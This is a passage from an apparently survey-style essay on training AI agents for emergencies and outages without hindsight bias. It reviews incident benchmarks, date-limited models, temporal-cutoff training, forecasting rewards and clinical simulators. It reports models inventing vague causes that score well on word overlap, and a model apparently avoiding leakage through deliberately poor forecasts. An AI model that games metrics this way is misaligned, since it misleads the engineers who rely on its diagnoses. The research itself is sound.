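When a large website or cloud service fails, engineers have to find the fault while customers are locked out. Computers automatically record measurements and error messages, known as telemetry, throughout the failure. Companies often write a review afterwards and sometimes publish it. An outage can therefore leave both a detailed live record and a hindsight account, which is rare for other emergencies.

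AI tools for outages draw on both kinds of record. *EviRCA* (2026) distinguishes tools that learn from past incident reports from those that examine telemetry. Tools that learn from reports can summarise a problem, suggest a broad type of cause and recommend a remedy, but cannot locate the fault in a running system. In tools that examine telemetry, the model often selects what to inspect and writes programs to inspect it.

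*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict causes and remedies from incident reports. In one case, a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, stopped users from uploading files. The model correctly identified file uploads as the problem but gave the cause as a "backend service, API, or database", a description that could fit many outages. Models often invented plausible causes like this when the report contained little detail.

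The wrong answer still scored well because the automatic scoring measured its word overlap with the real explanation. Incident reports often follow the pattern "A happened due to B", so a model can produce something that reads like a finished review by copying the symptom and adding a vague cause, even though an engineer in the middle of an outage would learn almost nothing from it.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) is closer to the work of diagnosis. It created 754 faults in two demonstration services, an online shop and a train-ticket system, and saved the system's state each time. An agent then investigated with ordinary diagnostic tools and no written account to guide it. The best of 11 models found the correct cause in up to 78 per cent of the shop's cases and 68 per cent of the ticket system's.

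Models also often reached the right answer without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. GPT-5 did this in 33.1 per cent of the shop's cases and 29.4 per cent of the ticket system's. This partly supports the prediction that agents are bad at choosing what to find out, although a lucky or well-informed guess can save time in an outage. Guessing becomes dangerous when the remedy is hard to undo, such as deleting a damaged database.

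In these laboratory tests, the saved systems do not get worse while the agent investigates, so neither benchmark can show whether an agent would choose correctly between waiting for another reading and restarting a server immediately.

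## Trials of methods meant to close the gap

Researchers have tried to build models free of hindsight and to give agents practice at deciding without it. Few of them were thinking of emergencies. Their trials used old books, betting questions and hospital records, so the reader has to infer which of the seven predicted weaknesses each method would repair in an emergency agent.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

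A model cannot reveal an outcome that is absent from its training data. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare an ordinary model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove such knowledge. In 2025 they announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text written before a fixed year. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the family's cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946 and that its training corpus contains 80 billion tokens.

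Talkie, released in April 2026, is larger. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also describes a "modern twin" with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on the web corpus FineWeb. The twin did better on standard tests, but its lead shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930.

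The twins allow the kind of comparison that the argument's fourth premise needs, in which the model stays the same and the training text changes. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both twins on English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Many questions described a particular writer, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The researchers checked whether each twin gave a real passage from the period a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

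| Correct choices | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sentences and phrases | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Open-ended answers | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

So the training text affects how well a model can reproduce the outlook of people at a given time. But Talkie's training text also differs from web text in vocabulary and subject matter, so the comparison does not test the effect of hindsight alone. When Underwood and colleagues let models write their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones.

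Keeping later facts out is difficult. Talkie learned about the New Deal and the United Nations because the filter missed some later text. A modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged Talkie's answers during later training, and a smaller version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this process. To avoid such influence, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on answers made only of words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words. It remains far behind modern models, answering 43.3 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 per cent for a 2025 model about half its size.

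A date limit on training text also fails to remove hindsight about earlier events. TypewriterLM's training text ends in 1913, so it should contain nothing about the First World War, but it probably includes half a century of histories and memoirs of the Crimean War. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes the same point about Talkie, whose texts end in 1930 but do not all come from that year. Books make up more than 99 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus, while parliamentary debates, whose speakers did not know how the crises they discussed would end, make up 0.36 per cent.

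The exception is a crisis that was still under way, or had not yet begun, at the cutoff. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, Talkie's output treats a second world war as unlikely. A series of models with cutoffs in successive years could provide views of many crises from before their outcomes were known. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a corpus of old Polish texts, lists one such series, ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 2019 version's training data should contain nothing about the Covid-19 pandemic.

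Later knowledge can also enter through the choice of old texts. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives the example of a corpus of old financial news that covers only companies that survived. Similarly, if a model were trained on the State Department cables that historians chose from the 1970s, none of its training text would date from after 1979, but the selection would still reflect what turned out to matter. Date-limited models are therefore better suited to fair tests of forecasting than to repairing any of the seven weaknesses.

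### Training a model to respect a time limit

Another option is to leave the later knowledge in place and train the model to recognise it. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, and trained it to write critiques like those a stronger model had written. Each critique explained which facts came after the cutoff and whether the answer was acceptable. The researchers varied the wording and position of the time limit so that the model would not learn to respond to only one phrasing. For questions about events, they also set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event.

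They then asked the model to answer questions directly, without writing a critique first.

| | Leakage on dated events | Leakage in encyclopedia-style descriptions | Accurate claims in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction only | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| The same model, told to check its own answer | 29.50% | 22.01% | 62.81% |
| The same model, trained to imitate correct answers | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
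| The same model, trained on critiques | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| GPT-5.4, instruction only | 22.25% | 13.28% | 81.37% |

Training on critiques nearly eliminated leakage on dated events but reduced it by only about a third in the descriptions. The effect largely carried over to wordings the model had not seen in training. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques with ordinary fact-checking, leakage in the descriptions went back up to 22.01 per cent, so the model also needed training in judging dates.

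The 0.75 per cent figure needs care because an answer about an event counts as leaked if it matches what happened, so a refusal or a wrong guess counts as a success. Refusing is sensible when nobody could have foreseen the event, but an emergency agent has to estimate. In the earlier test on share prices, GPT-4o seems to have avoided leaking by giving bad forecasts.

If a model can ignore what happened later without losing its judgment, developers could test it on well-documented past emergencies, and perhaps have it practice on them. The method would not supply the doubts and false leads that histories leave out, and it has been tried only on two fairly small models.

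### Forecasts that later events grade

Outcome-based training uses hindsight only to score the model's predictions. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model being trained is given information from before a certain date, and a separate model with access to later news determines what happened. In a typical question from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the model must use news up to 15 January 2026 to estimate the chance that the Trump administration will announce an end to its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian goods, or suspend them, before 1 March.

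A common reward is the negative Brier score. If an event happens 30 per cent of the time, a model that always forecasts 30 per cent scores −0.21 on average. A model that always rules the event out scores −0.30, and one that always predicts it with certainty scores −0.70. Over many questions, the reward therefore favours forecasts that match how often the event happens, even though each event either happens or does not. This avoids the problem with imitating lucky winners, because bold forecasts lose more on other questions than they gain on the lucky ones.

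In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used a similar reward to train the open model gpt-oss-120b on 4,972 questions about sudden jumps in a monthly index of trade disruption. They tested it on 452 later questions, and disruptions followed in 10.4 per cent of those cases.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Disruptions among the tenth of cases it rated riskiest |
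|---|---|---|
| Same forecast every time, based on past frequency | 0.0952 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.1203 | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.1433 | 13.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.0791 | 34.8% |

Before training, the model did worse than a forecaster who ignored the news. Its probabilities differed from the real frequencies by 17.4 percentage points on average. Because disruptions were rare, underestimates could account for at most 10.4 of those points, so overestimates must account for at least 7. This fits the prediction about false alarms, whatever caused the overestimates. Training cut the average error to about 5 points. The share of answers that mentioned how often such events normally happen rose from 9 to 50 per cent.

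The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which develops this kind of training. They also left out data from before 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of the Covid-19 shock, which made the task more stable but excluded the emergency that would have been most useful here.

In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model had to find its own evidence. It was trained on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a betting site, and forecast most of them on several dates before the result. For each forecast, it could run calculations and search and read only news published by that date. All the events happened after the release of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air.

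On 230 new events, training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors across every possible answer, and giving each answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. The answer the model rated most likely was right 50.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.6. The betting market still did better. On a geometric average, it gave the correct answer about 1.5 times the probability that the trained model did, down from about twice before training.

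To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues took the articles found by the trained and untrained versions of the model and gave each set to the same readers, including two unrelated models. Every reader forecast slightly better with the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the two versions read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. Training therefore improved the model's probabilities much more than its choice of what to look up.

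Training on several forecast dates per event instead of one helped most when the result was far away. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. An emergency agent needs to make early judgments from little evidence, though it would usually have minutes to make them.

The trial did less to correct the predicted slowness in revising views. One version kept a notebook of its beliefs from date to date, but it did slightly worse than the version that started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues suggest this was because each forecast was rewarded separately, so a note earned no reward for improving a later forecast.

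Small choices in training can also undo the benefit. One common technique divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the model's attempts at a question. Ye and colleagues found that this made forecasts overconfident but hardly changed how often the answer rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can similarly drift towards 0 or 100 per cent when outcome-based training goes on too long.

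These studies replayed questions that had already been settled. *FutureWorld* (2026) used live questions instead, so the model could not read articles updated after the event. Over eight consecutive days of training, forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. But neither kind of question gives practice in acting, because the model cannot prevent the event, use up a battery or lose time by asking for another reading.

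### Practice in simulated emergencies

A simulator can supply those consequences. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital records. A model called DiagGym learned from 114,239 cases to produce a plausible result for any test. An agent called DiagAgent then practised ordering tests and deciding when to stop. It earned rewards for a correct diagnosis, for ordering tests on a reference list and for finishing within 12 turns.

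The largest DiagAgent diagnosed 62.6 per cent of simulated cases correctly, about 11 percentage points more than the best rival. It took an average of 6.7 turns, while DeepSeek-V3 stopped after about 2.5. It also ordered 52 per cent of the reference tests, more than four times as many as the strongest rivals. Agents that practised did better than models of the same size that had only imitated written cases. This is good evidence that practice can help models choose better what to find out and stop them deciding too early.

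DiagAgent's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank to less than 4 points on cases from other sources. Even on those cases, DiagAgent had the advantage of using the simulator it was trained on, and the models it was compared with are now old.

The simulator, DiagGym, also has hindsight because it receives each patient's final diagnosis before it produces any results. Zhu and colleagues found that giving a simulator the outcome of a case can lead it to make the results fit the disease. The reference list has a similar problem. A language model compiled it by keeping the tests that were most informative about the final diagnosis and dropping routine ones, so DiagAgent could lose marks for a sensible test that found nothing.

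*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulator that reveals recorded test results one at a time instead of inventing them. But a hospital record contains no results for tests that nobody ordered, so the agent cannot learn what those tests would have shown.

Practice can even strengthen a mistaken belief. An agent trained in a simulator built from the written accounts in the river example would learn that evacuating at every sign of flooding is worthwhile, and more practice would reinforce that belief. The developer could prevent the error by using a count of all high-water days to set how often high water leads to a flood in the simulator.

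The written accounts would also lack most of the false reports. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) adds some back by corrupting part of the evidence and checking how the agent responds. Its agent makes 20 to 30 decisions per case and can hand the case to a human. This method could reduce misplaced trust in reports, although each case still follows a published account of a real patient. By contrast, *What Will Happen Next* (2026) generates emergencies with language models and rates them partly on logical consistency. Under that standard, the contradictory readings on Apollo 13 might count as a fault in the scenario.

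Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake in a disaster simulator. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025), an agent reduced its incorrect decisions to 12 per cent by practising on a set of scenarios. A designer who marked choices as incorrect because they ended badly would build outcome bias into the reward.

Some omissions have nothing to do with hindsight. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, compared simulated volunteers with 6.6 million participation records from Shenzhen, mostly from the pandemic. They measured how unevenly each person's activity was spread:

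B = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

Here m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the time between one activity and the next. B is −1 for perfectly regular activity, about 0 for random timing and closer to 1 for bursts separated by long pauses. Two-thirds of the active real volunteers met the researchers' test for bursts, which required a B of at least 0.3. None of the volunteers in a standard language-model simulation did, and their median B was −0.14.

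Zhang and colleagues blame the simulator's fixed turns rather than the model's training text. Their fix depended on the live records, which they used to set when each simulated person would act, while the model still chose what the person did. This raised the median to about 0.37. An agent that practised on the original version would have learned to manage helpers who arrived at a steady rate and might have been unprepared for many arriving at once.

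### Better records

Nobody appears to have trained an emergency agent on decision logs or intra-action reviews and measured the result. The argument for using these records is based on what other existing records lack.

A decision log records the options, doubts and reasons at the time of a choice. An invented entry for the fourteenth minute of the Apollo 13 emergency might read: "Tank reads zero. Probably a dead sensor, 70 per cent. Otherwise a leak. Ask crew to look outside." It contains a belief that proved wrong, an alternative and a way to tell which is right. A developer could also turn the 70 per cent estimate into a training question for outcome-based methods. Such entries could help an agent learn when to trust a report, what to check and when to change its mind. Entries that included rejected options would also show possibilities that nobody tried.

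As the cardiac-arrest records showed, keeping the log takes effort when responders can least spare it, so someone who is not directing the response should keep it, or an audio recorder should capture what responders say. The log could record answers to the three questions that British fire commanders learned to ask themselves, as long as answering them does not slow the response.

WHO's intra-action reviews need less minute-by-minute attention, and they could give a model examples of an organisation revising its plans. But participants may misremember what they believed earlier, so a review would be more reliable if it quoted dated log entries. A second review showing what had changed would also make the first more useful, but few countries have published one.

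Releasing these records raises harder problems, because emergency logs contain patients' details, home addresses and the weaknesses of power stations. *DeEscalWild* (2026), which concerns training police to calm confrontations, notes that privacy limits have held back public datasets of body-camera footage. Removing names may not be enough. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from passages of earnings calls, and a language model still identified 70 per cent of the companies. A flood or a plane crash would often be easier to recognise than a company. Removing times and places as well would protect people better, but a learner needs the times to see what a commander knew at each point.

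People may also write less candidly if they expect publication, as Kissinger's fear of written records shows. A log of carefully worded excuses would be worse than no log, because it would look like a live record. But if the records were kept secret, outsiders would depend on inquiries to obtain them.

One partial compromise is to publish transcripts but not sound, as US investigators do with cockpit recordings. Emergency services could also delay release until court cases have ended, or let developers train models on unpublished logs in a secure facility. The last option would protect bystanders better, but outsiders could not check what the model had learned, and it might still repeat parts of its training text.

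Exercises would be an easier place to start. They involve no real patients and fewer secrets, and participants do not know how they will end. The organisers would have to ask explicitly for alternatives, because the British committees filmed during exercises seldom discussed any. The exercises should also include alarms that lead to no emergency, or the recordings would have the same bias as the histories.

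### Writing the missing deliberation afterwards

Where no log exists, a language model could write the doubts and reasons that a finished account leaves out. For DiagAgent's training data, Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 turn hospital records into 15,324 step-by-step cases. The tests and their results came from the records, but DeepSeek-V3 invented the provisional diagnosis at each step and the reason for ordering the next test.

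It did this with access to the discharge notes, which gave the final diagnosis. A filter removed cases that revealed the diagnosis too early. Such a filter can catch the name of a disease, but it would probably miss a case in which the doctor never seriously considers a wrong diagnosis. The researchers did not measure how much hindsight remained. The mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a good deal did, because a model that could see the solution expressed far less doubt.

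DiagAgent imitated only 1,000 of these cases before it began to practise, which limited the influence of the invented reasons. A model trained by imitation alone on all the cases would depend much more on those reasons.

A safer procedure would show the writing model the record only up to each decision, save the model's reasoning, and then reveal the next entry. The model might still have learned the outcome of a famous emergency in training, so a checker trained by Ding and colleagues' method could look for facts that became known only after the decision. The checker could not detect missing doubts. If the writing model had learned from hindsight accounts that causes are usually obvious, it would tend to portray commanders as recognizing them easily.

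Researchers could test how well a model reconstructs the discussion during an emergency from the official report. They would choose emergencies with unpublished recordings, give the model the report, and count how many of the false leads and rejected options in each recording appeared in its reconstruction. A fluent reconstruction that left out most of them would be poor training material.

Outcome-based training produces deliberation in another way, because the model writes its reasoning before it learns the answer. In the supply-chain trial, the share of answers in which the model revised an intermediate estimate rose from 33 to 100 per cent. Another language model checked each answer for a revision but did not judge whether the revision was sensible. The model in the trial was also forecasting trade statistics, and no one has yet tested whether practice at revising such estimates would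 help an agent whose next action could make an emergency worse.
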